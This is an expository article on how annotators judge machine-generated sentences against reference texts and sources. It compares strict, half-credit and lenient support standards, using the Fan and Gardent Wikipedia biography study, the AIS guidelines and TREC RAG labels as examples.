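# Judging Generated Text Sentence by Sentence: Factuality, Coverage and the All-or-Nothing Standard

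## What it means to judge a generated sentence against a text

Language models can write fluent prose that contains wrong facts. Researchers and companies therefore check samples of the output and publish the percentage of sentences that are factual, or the percentage that are hallucinated. In much of this checking, a person reads a generated sentence and a reference text that the evaluators have chosen, then decides whether the text supports the sentence.

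An annotator, someone who labels generated text by following written instructions, makes this judgment. What annotators see varies a little between studies. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) showed annotators a news article and a one-sentence summary of it, and had them mark any words in the summary that the article did not support. The RAG track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and then writes an answer from them. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), the judge read an answer sentence and the passage cited for it, then chose full support, partial support or no support. In a second condition, the judge also saw the label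 a language model had already chosen.

*Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (Fan and Gardent, 2022), a study of machine-written biographies, gives the example of a generated sentence stating that a person was born in Chicago in 1968, judged against a text that gives only the birthplace. The text supports the city but not the year. Both sentences are clear, so closer reading won't help the annotator decide whether the generated sentence counts as supported, and the instructions have to specify the answer.

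A claim here is one piece of information that a reader can check by itself. The Chicago sentence makes two claims, one about the city and one about the year. The text supports only one of them, so the sentence is mixed, and the choice of rule affects how we judge mixed sentences.

### Three questions in one word

An annotator judging that sentence could be deciding whether it is true, whether a given source supports it, or whether a given reference text contains it.

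Truth depends on the person's actual birth. If the person was born in Chicago in 1968, the sentence is true, even if nobody ever wrote the date down. Support depends on the evidence, meaning the source document, cited passage or web page the annotator checks the sentence against. A newspaper profile that gives the city and the year supports the sentence, and a mistaken profile would support a false year just as well. Containment depends on the reference text, a human-written text on the same subject that serves as the standard of comparison. Here the reference gives no year, so it does not contain the whole sentence, even if the sentence is true and supported by the evidence.

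Wikipedia's verifiability policy relies on this distinction. Even an editor who is sure that something is true may not add it until a reliable source has published it.

The word "hallucination" conflates these questions. Early researchers in text generation used it for content unfaithful to a provided source, as Kim, Gal and colleagues recount in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). Later authors extended it to false statements about the world, and then to output that conflicts with instructions or with itself. Kim and colleagues conclude that the field has not agreed on a definition.

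Maynez and colleagues used the older meaning. In one of their examples, a model summarised an article about the London mayoral election and added the correct year, 2016, which the article did not mention. They called this kind of addition a "factual hallucination". They noted that researchers disagreed on whether a summary may contain such additions, and favoured allowing them when they improve the summary and it remains factual. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the newer meaning, "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which excludes the correct 2016.

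The same answer can count as a hallucination under one of the two usages and not the other. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. A researcher in open-domain question answering, where no document comes with the question, might not, because the answer is true.

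*HalluLens* (Bang et al., 2025) proposes using "factuality" for agreement with established world knowledge and "hallucination" for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data. The proposal is sensible, but annotation studies also use "factuality" to mean the share of generated units that some chosen evidence supports, and that is what the word means here.

Claims that are missing from a text should be distinguished from claims that the text contradicts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) does this with two formal rules for answers to factual questions. Under the reference faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference contradicts,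 or one specific factual claim that is untrue. Under both rules, a correct answer with nothing added passes, while a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail attached fails.

The faithfulness and correctness rules disagree about a correct answer with a true extra detail. If the person was born in 1968, the Chicago sentence is a hallucination by the faithfulness rule but acceptable by the correctness rule. A reference that omits the birth year neither supports nor contradicts 1968, while a reference that gives 1966 contradicts it. Valjakka and colleagues do not hold that one rule is right everywhere. When a system summarises a document, the evaluator often wants to know whether that document supports the summary.

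### What counts as support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, offer a test in ordinary English. A passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s" with whatever level of confidence the evaluators choose. For example, a passage might support "The person was born in Chicago" but not "The person was born in Chicago in 1968".

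A text can support a sentence without matching its wording. Rashkin and colleagues use a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The sentence under test says that Harrison was 25 years old when the album came out. The passage doesn't state his age, so the reader has to subtract one date from the other, yet the sentence passes. Maynez and colleagues likewise accepted paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. Annotators can still disagree without misreading the passage, because one may do the subtraction while another wants the age in print.

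A sentence must also be interpretable before anyone can judge it. An annotator cannot check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he is and when he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues therefore judge the fuller meaning a sentence has in context. In this example, the sentence about Harrison and the album expresses that fuller meaning.

The test deliberately leaves aside whether the sentence is true. Rashkin and colleagues avoid absolute judgments of factuality and treat the quality of the source as something to measure separately. Similarly, in *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) check whether a knowledge source that users consider trustworthy supports a statement, not whether the statement is true in some global sense.

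### Factuality and coverage

An evaluator can compare a generated text with a reference text in two directions. The evaluator looks for each part of the generated text in the reference to measure factuality, and for each part of the reference in the generated text to measure coverage.

Factuality = supported units in the generated text ÷ all units in the generated text

Coverage = units of the reference that appear in the generated text ÷ all units in the reference

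Factuality and coverage have different denominators, so they can vary independently. A biography consisting of a single correct sentence has perfect factuality but almost no coverage of a long reference article. A longer one might include everything in the reference along with many invented claims. People who work on search engines call these measures precision and recall. Min and colleagues say that their score measures only precision, and that a model may raise it by writing fewer facts.

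In the Chicago example, the reference sentence makes one claim, the city, and the output includes it, so coverage is complete. Only factuality is hard to judge, because the output also gives a year that the reference lacks. If the two sentences were swapped, so that the model wrote only "born in Chicago" and the reference also gave the year, factuality would be complete and coverage would be hard to judge, because the output would contain half of what the reference sentence says.

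### The unit and the standard

Both formulas count "units", which an evaluator has to define, usually as claims, sentences or whole answers. Min and colleagues chose the claim, which they call an atomic fact and define as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. Liu and colleagues define hallucination for the whole output, so one false claim anywhere in it is enough for the output to count as a hallucination. They add that how an evaluator divides free text into claims is a design decision that an evaluation should state openly.

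When the unit being judged is larger than a single claim, some units will be partly right, and the evaluator needs a standard for scoring them. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues' *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) defines the labels used at TREC. A sentence has full support if the cited passage backs all of its information, partial support if the passage backs some of it, and no support if the passage backs none. One of the paper's examples pairs several sentences with a passage on college scholarships, racial integration and the sports business. A sentence about how COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship gets no support. A sentence about how Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates, and about the inequality that remains, gets partial support; the passage mentions Robinson's entry into baseball.

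The strict standard is all or nothing: only full support counts, and partial support scores zero. Half credit gives partial support 0.5. The lenient standard counts partial support as support. All three fit one formula:

Score = (fully supported units + w × partially supported units) ÷ all units

Here w is 0 under the strict standard, 0.5 under half credit and 1 under the lenient standard. The table applies these values to the Chicago example and adds a web page that gives both the city and the year.

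| What the annotator judges | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generated sentence against the reference (factuality) | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Its two claims, one at a time, against the reference (factuality) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The reference sentence against the generated sentence (coverage) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The generated sentence against the web page (factuality) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

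The choice of standard changes only the top row's score, which goes from one end of the scale to the other even though nobody disagrees about Chicago or 1968. When the annotator judges the two claims separately, the standard makes no difference because each claim is either supported or not. It also makes no difference when the evidence is a page that includes the year, because the sentence is no longer only partly supported. None of the scores depends on whether the year is true. If the reference had given 1966 instead of omitting the year, the label would still be partial support and the top row would be the same, so these labels cannot distinguish a contradicted detail from a missing one.

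Evaluators choose the unit, the standard, the direction and the evidence separately, though a published figure rarely makes this obvious. The 2025 TREC track combines different choices in a single evaluation. To check whether citations support an answer, its assessors judge each sentence and give half credit for partial support. To check whether the answer includes what it should, they use "nuggets", short pieces of key information, and score strictly, so a vital nugget counts only if the answer fully supports it. One nugget in their example is that events such as the Olympics and the World Cup foster national pride. The answer partly supports this nugget and earns nothing for it, whereas a partly supported sentence would have earned 0.5. A smaller unit also doesn't settle which of the three questions the annotator is answering. Valjakka and colleagues point out that dividing an answer into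 claims clarifies what the evaluator is judging, but not whether the test is support from the reference or correctness.

Even when the standard is fixed, scores with familiar names can have different denominators. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer in which one sentence has a citation that partly supports it, one has a citation that fully supports it, and one has no citation. With half credit for partial support, the answer earns 1.5 points. They divide this by the two citations to get a weighted precision of 0.75, and by the three sentences to get a weighted recall of 0.5. Neither score measures coverage in the sense above, because neither involves checking a reference text for what the answer left out.

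Readers most often see the unsupported rate, commonly called the hallucination rate, which is the share of units that annotators judge unsupported under a stated standard. For the Chicago sentence, judged against its reference, the rate is 100% under the strict standard and 0% under the lenient one. Liu and colleagues ask what is being measured when somebody reports that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", and the same doubt applies to a single rate. If two systems each have a strict unsupported rate of 30%, three in ten of the first system's sentences might be entirely invented, while three in ten of the second's might be correct except for a date. Under the lenient standard, the first system's rate would stay at 30% and the second's would drop to zero. A reported rate therefore depends on the standard as well as the text.

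## A strict annotation study of generated Wikipedia biographies

The Chicago sentence comes from a study in which annotators applied the strict standard to whole sections of machine-written biographies. Fan and Gardent built a system that took a person's name and occupation, searched the web and selected up to 1,000 words of relevant text for each section. BART, a language model from 2019, wrote the section from that text, and the system listed its sources at the end. The same study appears in the 2022 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics under a different title, *Generating Biographies on Wikipedia*. Fan's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Text Generation with and without Retrieval*, had already reported the main figures. These figures reflect the technology of that time and don't show how current models perform.

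It was unusual to evaluate such work with human readers on this scale. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a systematic review of research on automated content for Wikipedia, groups studies by how they tested the output. The largest group, 44 studies, used computational measures without human oversight, mostly measures of how closely the wording resembled a source. Fan and Gardent also used such measures, then paid people to read the biographies.

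### What the annotators did

The annotators worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned about fifteen dollars an hour. They judged 100 sections of 200 to 500 words each, with one annotator per section. The screen showed the generated section beside the matching section of the real Wikipedia article, and highlighted one sentence at a time to keep the task manageable.

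For each generated sentence, the annotator judged whether its information was present in the reference section and whether it was present in the web document that the system had cited. For each sentence of the reference, the annotator then judged whether its information was present in the generated section. The first two judgments concern factuality in the sense used here, which does not require a sentence to be true, and the third concerns coverage.

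The appendix describes the pay and the display but does not reproduce the instructions. Fan and Gardent state the standard only in their discussion of results, where they write that they had asked for the entire sentence to be factual. It remains unclear how the annotators were to treat a paraphrase, or an age that a reader has to work out from two dates.

Fan and Gardent also forced each generated section to match its reference in length. This makes the comparison fairer, because length affects both factuality and coverage. But the system had to keep writing until it reached the length of the human text, even when it had found very little about the person, and it might have added less if it had been allowed to stop early.

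The study had two test sets, one of biographies in general and one of 1,527 biographies of women. Fan and Gardent assembled the women's set because the web often has less information about women. The word overlap between the Wikipedia article and the web pages found for it averaged 39.8% in the general set and 24.9% in the women's set. Fan and Gardent don't specify which set the 100 sections came from, so we can't tell how favourable the web evidence was.

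### The three percentages

Fan and Gardent report that 68% of the information in the generated sections was not in the reference, and 71% of the information in the reference was not in the generated sections. Web evidence validated 17% of the added information. The paper describes these as percentages of "information", but the annotators judged sentences, so the figures are probably percentages of sentences.

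The 17% is easy to misread. Fan makes the denominator explicit in the thesis by asking how much of the 68% is accurate, and answering that the web evidence validates 17% of the added information. The share of the whole output that was both added and validated is therefore much smaller:

Added and validated = 0.17 × 68% ≈ 12%

Added and not validated = 68% − 12% ≈ 56%

Neither figure is in the paper or the thesis, but both follow directly from the published figures. These two figures and the 32% that annotators found in the reference add up to 100% of the generated text.

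| What the annotators found | Share of generated text |
|---|---|
| In the reference section | 32% |
| Not in the reference section, but in the cited web document | about 12% |
| Not in either text | about 56% |

Anyone who took 17% as a share of the whole output would put the last row at 51%.

One of the study's automatic measures was even stricter. Fan and Gardent used a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a generated sentence only if it and some sentence in the reference each followed from the other. Only 17.9% of the full system's sentences passed. Under this rule, a generated sentence fails if it is less detailed than its counterpart, even when the reference contains everything in it. The annotators did not require sentences to match in this way and could look for the information anywhere in the reference section. That may be why they passed 32%,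 although the two figures may not come from the same sections.

### Why 68% is not a hallucination rate

The first question compares a generated sentence with one section of one article, so a true detail may be missing from the reference. Wikipedia may omit it altogether, or the article may have it in another section. If a generated "Career" section mentions a university degree that the real article puts under "Early Life", the annotator won't find it in the reference. The 68% therefore doesn't show that the system made up two-thirds of what it wrote. In a post for Meta AI (2022), Fan wrote that the figure "could mean several things". The system may have been good at finding relevant material without copying the existing article, but it was also hard to know which information was accurate.

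The 56% is closer to a hallucination rate but still not one, because the annotators checked only the sources the system had cited. A true statement documented only elsewhere on the web counts as unsupported.

The strict standard can also fail a sentence whose claims all have support. Suppose the reference gives Chicago but no year, while the cited web page gives 1968 but no birthplace. Each claim in the Chicago sentence is in one of the two texts, but neither text contains the whole sentence. An annotator applying the strict standard has to answer no to both questions, so the sentence falls in the 56%. That row of the table therefore means "not wholly in either text", which is a weaker finding than "unsupported".

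None of this makes the system reliable. The randomly chosen biographies in the appendix contain errors that a reader can spot without any source. One introduces Joan Paton as an ornithologist who died in 1962, then says she joined the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1964, retired in 1972 and died in 1984. Another describes Ashley McKenzie as a Canadian film director born in Montreal, then in the next section as the London-born daughter of a member of the Beatles, and in the one after that as a contestant on *The X Factor*. The 56% figure does not separate inventions like these from a correct birth year that happens to be missing from the cited page.

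A newer benchmark, *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), does separate contradiction from absence. It tested deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report, against 100 recent Wikipedia articles that had passed a quality review by editors. A language model extracted individual facts and compared them, using separate labels for contradiction and insufficient evidence. Depending on the agent, between 7.6% and 24.7% of the generated statements conflicted with Wikipedia. A text can overlap little with its reference and still rarely contradict it. Gemini-3-pro Deep Research covered only 28.8% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles, but just 7.6% of its statements contradicted them.

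The best coverage any agent achieved in that benchmark was 30.76%. Its closeness to the 29% in the biography study means little, because Wang and colleagues had a model check extracted facts across whole articles, while people judged sentences in single sections for the biography study.

### Why the overlap was low

Fan and Gardent offer two explanations for the low overlap. One is that the system often never received the information. They examined 250 sentences from the reference biographies by hand and found that for about half, the information was not in the web evidence. For the other half, it was partially present, but the system had not retrieved it. The search excluded Wikipedia and returned at most 20 pages per person, and the system could use only about 40 sentences from those pages to write each section.

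The two halves are a little puzzling because neither includes sentences that the system did retrieve, yet the annotators found 29% of the reference information in the output. Perhaps the 250 sentences were ones missing from the output, although the paper describes them only as taken from reference biographies. Either way, the check better explains the 71% than the 68%, because it shows why Wikipedia's material is missing from the output but not where the system got what it wrote instead.

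Fan and Gardent used the category "partially present" in their own check, but the annotators' results do not include it.

The other explanation is that sentences often match only partly. The Chicago sentence, for example, would be among the 68% because of its extra year. Fan and Gardent describe this as a difficulty in assessing whether two sentences contain the same core knowledge. They do not estimate how many of the failed sentences are partial matches.

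### Does strictness make hallucination clearer?

Fan and Gardent nevertheless defend the standard. They report that the annotators applied it precisely, marking partly factual sentences as not factual, and argue that this strictness gives a clearer understanding of sentence-level hallucination. This defence is new in the 2022 paper, since Fan's thesis had discussed the Chicago example only as a reason for the low overlap.

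The argument holds for the sentences that passed, because if an annotator applied the rule correctly, every detail in the 32% is in the reference. A more lenient rule would not guarantee this. The rule also suits the purpose of the system. Fan and Gardent hoped its drafts would give Wikipedia's human writers a starting point, and a writer has to repair a sentence with one wrong date even if the rest is fine. With this rule, the annotators did not have to decide how much of a sentence needs to match.

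The all-or-nothing standard works much less well for the sentences that failed, because the 68% counts a correct statement with one extra detail the same as a false claim that a film director's father was in the Beatles. The figure shows how many sentences need attention, but not how much the system invented. Partial matching can't easily explain both why the measured overlap is misleadingly low and why the measurement is clear.

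A third label would have settled how much difference the standard made. Let p be the percentage of generated sentences that were only partly in the reference. The percentage counted as absent from the reference is then:

Strict: 68%

Half credit: 68% − p/2

Lenient: 68% − p

Since the annotators recorded no partial label, p could be anything from zero to 68%. The half-credit figure could then be anywhere from 34% to 68%, and the lenient figure anywhere from zero to 68%. If a quarter of the failed sentences were mixed, the lenient figure would be 51%. If half were, it would be 34%. Fan's post for Meta AI mentions "many cases in which sentences were only partially verifiable", so p was probably not negligible, but "many" is too vague to give a number. The annotators must have noticed at least some of these sentences to mark them as the rule required, but their answers don't distinguish them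 from the other failed sentences.

The study also has no agreement figure, because only one annotator reviewed each section, so readers can't check how consistently the annotators applied the rule. This matters more under a strict standard, where a disagreement about one detail can reverse the verdict on a whole sentence. One annotator might accept a loose paraphrase that another would reject, and this would appear in the results only as a difference between sections.

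Repeating an evaluation was feasible at the time. In another chapter of the thesis, Fan had people compare conversations from different dialogue systems, repeated the study on three different days with new evaluators, and found agreement of around 73%. That figure does not apply to the biographies, because choosing the better of two conversations is a different task from checking facts. But it makes the claim that annotators were "very precise" harder to accept without a second reading.

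### Five levels of support instead of two

Brahman, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Grounded Keys-to-Text Generation*, took the opposite approach to a very similar problem. Their systems received a person or other subject, a list of the kinds of information to include, such as birth date or spouse, and a set of passages, mostly from the web. The systems used these to write a paragraph, and the reference was a section of a Wikipedia article. BART was again one of the models. The annotators again worked on Mechanical Turk and saw one sentence at a time, but they chose from five labels.

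| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Very well supported | The source supports all parts of the sentence |
| Well supported | The source supports most parts |
| Mediocrely supported | The source supports some parts |
| Badly supported | The source does not support most parts |
| Very badly supported | The source does not support any part |

Brahman and colleagues preferred this scale to a yes-or-no decision because a sentence might contain several facts. On their scale the Chicago sentence would presumably be "mediocrely supported".

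The scale's middle labels overlap, because a sentence with one supported claim out of four is both partly supported and mostly unsupported. The instructions above the five options add to the confusion by telling annotators that a sentence is not supported if it contains information absent from the source, which is essentially the strict standard. They also treat absent and contradictory information alike, as the TREC labels do. In one worked example, an army officer graduates from the military academy in 1845, but the source gives the year as 1839.

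Three annotators rated each paragraph, so their agreement could be measured. But the agreement figure in the paper, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, is for the separate task of checking whether the reference texts contained the listed facts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Brahman and colleagues published average support ratings, converted to percentages. They tested four ways of choosing passages, each on 100 subjects. Scores for how well the reference material supported the generated text ranged from 43.36% to 62.00%, depending on the method. Scores for how well the generated text supported the reference material ranged from 48.95% to 58.92% and also included yes-or-no judgments about individual facts.

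The score of 62.00% is an average of graded ratings, so it can't be read as the share of sentences with full support. A paragraph in which every sentence is half right can have the same average as one in which half the sentences are perfect and the rest are invented. The strict result therefore can't be recovered from these averages, just as the lenient result can't be recovered from the 68%. With the individual ratings, readers could count only the "very well supported" sentences to get the strict score, and use the lower labels to see how much partial support that score leaves out. Researchers who use a graded scale therefore need to publish how often annotators chose each label.

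## How annotation guidelines define a fully supported sentence

Fan and Gardent asked for whole sentences to be factual but did not publish instructions for difficult cases. Rashkin and colleagues published theirs in full, with worked examples. They first posted their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in 2021. It builds on the "according to" test.

### The two stages of AIS

At the first stage, the annotator sees the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether all of the output is understandable. In one example, a user asks when it last snowed in England on Christmas Day, and the system replies "it was in 2009, but it was white". The annotator should answer no, because "it" has no clear meaning and "but" is hard to interpret. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source because readers tend to be forgiving and might use it to fill in whatever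 the output left out.

If the annotator answers yes, the source appears, and the annotator decides whether it fully supports all of the information in the output. One source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened. An answer of "1904" passes, but "late 1904" fails because the source does not give the time of year. Partial support and no support get the same label, "not fully attributable". An answer can pass without being relevant to the question. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, a system listed the bands involved, and its answer passed because the source listed them too.

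The formal definition of AIS applies to single sentences, but Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole outputs, including summaries several sentences long. They reasoned that two statements can each be supported and still mislead together, for example if the summary puts events in the wrong order.

The first stage also changes the denominator of the second, because the AIS score is the share of understandable outputs that have full support. In one test, a small language model answered questions from a document before and after training on that task. Before training, 43.0% of its answers were understandable, and 82.6% of those had full support. After training, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. The support scores look similar, but multiplying the two stages gives the share of all answers that passed both:

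Before training: 0.430 × 82.6% ≈ 36%

After training: 0.990 × 87.9% ≈ 87%

### How well annotators agree

Nine full-time annotators rated the outputs after training and a pilot round in which they had to justify every rating in writing. Five of them judged each output, and the majority decided its rating. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

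| Task | Is it understandable? | Is it fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in a conversation | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Chatting about a topic, using a Wikipedia sentence | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Summarising news articles | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Describing highlighted cells in a table | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Any two annotators gave the same answer to the support question about nine times in ten. They agreed less with the experts, two of the paper's authors, who judged 50 examples from each of two tasks and discussed them until they agreed. The annotators' alpha against that consensus was 0.54 for question answering and 0.61 for news summaries. It was −0.04, no better than chance, on whether the news summaries were understandable. The experts were more critical than the annotators, although both had the same written rule.

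Agreement also doesn't show that annotators are right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check sentences in AI-written research reports on their own subjects, and hid test sentences with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test sentences correctly. Four-fifths of these sentences contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every one would have scored 80%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after the specialists reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of three AI checkers, one after another. Their task was harder than the AIS task because they had to check each sentence against the research literature, not a single document.

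### Should partial support count as failure?

As in the biography study, the strict rule guarantees that every detail in a passing sentence is supported. If "late 1904" could pass, a reader wouldn't know which part of the sentence might lack support and would have to check both the year and the season.

A small error can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites an article about a title fight between Conor McGregor and the champion, Jose Aldo, who was defending his belt for the eighth time. A generated summary called it McGregor's eighth defence. Most of the details match the article, so a rule that rewarded matching details would give the sentence credit even though it makes the challenger the champion.

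The other, practical argument is that yes-or-no questions make the task much simpler for annotators. Rashkin and colleagues chose them for this reason, although they accept that some uses call for finer measures. An annotator can see that "late" has no support without deciding whether the sentence is half right or three-quarters right. Huang and colleagues also judge whole sentences, partly because splitting them into claims introduces errors of its own, and they give each sentence the label of its worst claim.

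The main objection to a binary label is that it gives a nearly right sentence and an invented one the same score. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, used such a label when they built Persuaficial, a benchmark of persuasive text written by language models. At one step, a model condensed a human-written passage into a single neutral sentence, and annotators marked the sentence as factual only if the passage explicitly stated everything in it. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 sentences. A sentence counted as accurate only if both approved it, and about 91% met this standard.

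Modzelewski and colleagues describe most of the mismatches as minor, and give the example of "Introduce the law!" becoming "The law will be introduced." Whether that change is minor is debatable, because it turns a demand into a prediction. The label doesn't show how serious the mismatch is, since the sentence would get the same label if the model had invented the law.

Annotators can instead correct the text. In *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues, 2024), they made the smallest edits that would remove the errors from generated summaries. The project's training data includes a sentence about the actor Micheal Ward: "His films include 'Blue Story' (2018) and 'The Old Guard' (2020)." The source mentions only *Blue Story* and dates it to 2019, so the corrected version is "His films include 'Blue Story'." The original sentence scores zero under the strict rule, but the edit shows which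 words the source supports. Across summaries by eight models, about 4% of words were wrong, and two annotators agreed fairly well on which ones to change (kappa 0.63).

Counting wrong words has the opposite weakness, because it would rate the McGregor sentence as almost correct when only one name needs changing. The strict rule works well for deciding whether a sentence can stand as written, but it needs a second label to record what is wrong. Huang and colleagues' annotators, for instance, also choose an error category for each sentence they reject.

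A strict standard can also penalise good writing. Only 54.1% of the understandable human-written news summaries in the AIS study were fully supported. One said that Blackpool were bottom of their football division, which the article did not state. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the journalist expected sports readers to know the standings.

### Paraphrase, inference and outside knowledge

Annotators who accept the strict rule still have to decide what "all of the information" includes. A change of wording is the easiest case. If the source reports that fighters shot down a jet on 24 November and that officials opened its "black box" in Moscow on Friday, a summary can put both facts in one sentence. Ding and colleagues call this explicit support, because every event in the summary has an equivalent in the source. The guidelines in *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers,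 are stricter about terminology. A statement has full support only if the citations directly address all of its key terms, and it does not have full support if it contains a distinct medical term that the source never uses.

The guidelines differ more sharply on inference. The AIS instructions give the example of a table listing the number of Albanians, Serbs and Roma in a town. A caption that calls Albanians the largest group counts as supported, because a reader can easily work this out from the table. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, also accepts claims that an annotator can reasonably infer from the cited excerpts. Huang and colleagues allow an inference only if it is transparent and logically valid. Modzelewski and colleagues rule out added interpretation and generalisation. For example, if the source reports that Adam Smith fainted after a vaccination,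 the sentence "People fainted after COVID-19 vaccination" is not supported. Whether inference is allowed also matters for clinical notes, where a reader might infer a diagnosis from a prescription.

Some inferences depend on facts outside the source. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a sentence that gives the running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the annotator also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The formal test refers to a "generic hearer", but they acknowledge that real annotators differ in background and expertise.

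Ding and colleagues consider this a serious gap. In their main example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won six green jackets, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would find the summary fully supported. An earlier benchmark, FaithBench, labeled such cases "benign" or "questionable", but Ding and colleagues found the definitions too subjective to apply consistently. They replaced them with labels based on what follows logically from the document (D) and from outside knowledge (E). Two graduate students applied the new labels to 2,044 summary sentences, most of them written by language models from 2025 or earlier.

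| Label | When it applies | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D implies the sentence and contains an equivalent of each part | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | D implies the sentence, but some part is not explicit | 13% |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not imply the sentence, but D and E together do | 9% |
| Fabricated | D and E together do not imply the sentence, and D does not contradict it | 12% |
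| Contradicting | D implies that the sentence is false | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of the sentence or document lead to different labels | under 1% |

The remaining sentences made no factual claim. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every out-dependent label, so they could not rely on their own knowledge alone.

The unsupported rate is 15% if out-dependent sentences count as supported and 24% if they don't. The gap is wider for GPT-5. 6% of its sentences were fabricated or contradicting and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous, so its rate could be 6% or 22%, depending on whether the second group counts as supported.

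However, the out-dependent label covers more than common knowledge. Suppose a sentence gives a person's birthplace as Chicago and birth year as 1968, but the reference gives only the city. If a reliable web page confirms the year, the sentence is out-dependent, even though few readers would know the year. The label separates facts that an annotator can verify elsewhere from inventions, but it doesn't define how much a writer may expect readers to know.

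### Pronouns and missing context

In the AIS instructions, "he is played by Bill Hayes" is acceptable after a question about who plays Doug and Julie in *Days of Our Lives*, because the context makes clear that "he" is Doug. Annotators may not use the source to interpret the output, so an unclear pronoun fails at the first stage.

The source can also be unclear about whom it describes. One system wrote that Ann Veneman had received an award from the University of California, Davis, but the source referred to its subject only as "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five annotators refused to assume that this was the same person. In a similar case, the source mostly referred to John Mayer by surname alone, and the annotators accepted the sentence but the experts did not. Rashkin and colleagues concluded that instructions need to specify when a surname is enough to identify someone.

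Ding and colleagues use the label "ambiguous" for sentences with more than one reasonable reading. One summary described a chemical plant as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but doesn't date the move, so it supports the sentence only if "in 2007" refers to the protests. Annotators recorded the label for each reading and didn't have to choose between them.

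### Opinions, hedges and sentences without claims

One AIS example says that Louis XIV, the successor of Louis XIII, "was a very good person". It fails because the source confirms the succession but not the opinion. Huang and colleagues' annotators assess only a sentence's factual claims, and they use the label "none" for sentences without any, such as moral judgments. Under their rule, the Louis XIV sentence would apparently pass because the source confirms the succession.

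Guidelines also differ on whether a writer may drop the attribution of a claim. Suppose an article quotes a named economist who believes that a policy caused a recession, and the summary states as fact that it did. Modzelewski and colleagues consider it an error to restate an opinion as fact. Ding and colleagues treat quotations from a clearly identified source as reliable, so a summary may state their content with confidence. If the source is anonymous, the summary must express uncertainty.

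A similar problem arises when a source reports that a drug may reduce pain and the answer states that it does. For *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), research assistants compared pairs of claims, one as strong as the cited passage and one stronger, and decided whether the passage failed to justify the stronger one. Ding and colleagues told the AI models they tested as judges that a summary may be less certain than its source but not more certain.

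Some sentences, such as "Would you like to learn more?", contain nothing to check. Ding and colleagues label these "no-fact", along with a model's notes about its own summary. AIS does not cover questions. The score depends on whether such sentences stay in the denominator. If six of an answer's ten sentences have full support and two others are questions to the user, its factuality is 60% with the questions included and 75% without them.

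### Two sources, missing evidence and contradiction

If a sentence mentions both Chicago and 1968, one cited page may support only the place and another only the year. *MedCite* annotators would first judge the citations together and find full support, then judge each one alone and find partial support. AIS also permits reasoning across several passages.

Many guidelines use one label for missing evidence and contradiction. In an AIS example, the answer says six basketball players had each won a certain award four times, but according to the source, four of them had won it three times. This answer fails, as does "late 1904", which its source neither confirms nor contradicts. *VetScore* annotators also answer "no" whether the excerpts contradict a claim or just don't support it, even if they believe the claim is true.

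In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), annotators have separate labels for "contradicted" and "not supported". They must also copy out the sentences that justify their choice and explain it in about ten words, so another person can check the decision. Huang and colleagues also distinguish "contradictory" from "inconclusive", and a single contradicted claim makes the whole sentence contradictory. But they merged the two labels into "unsupported" when they scored automated checkers.

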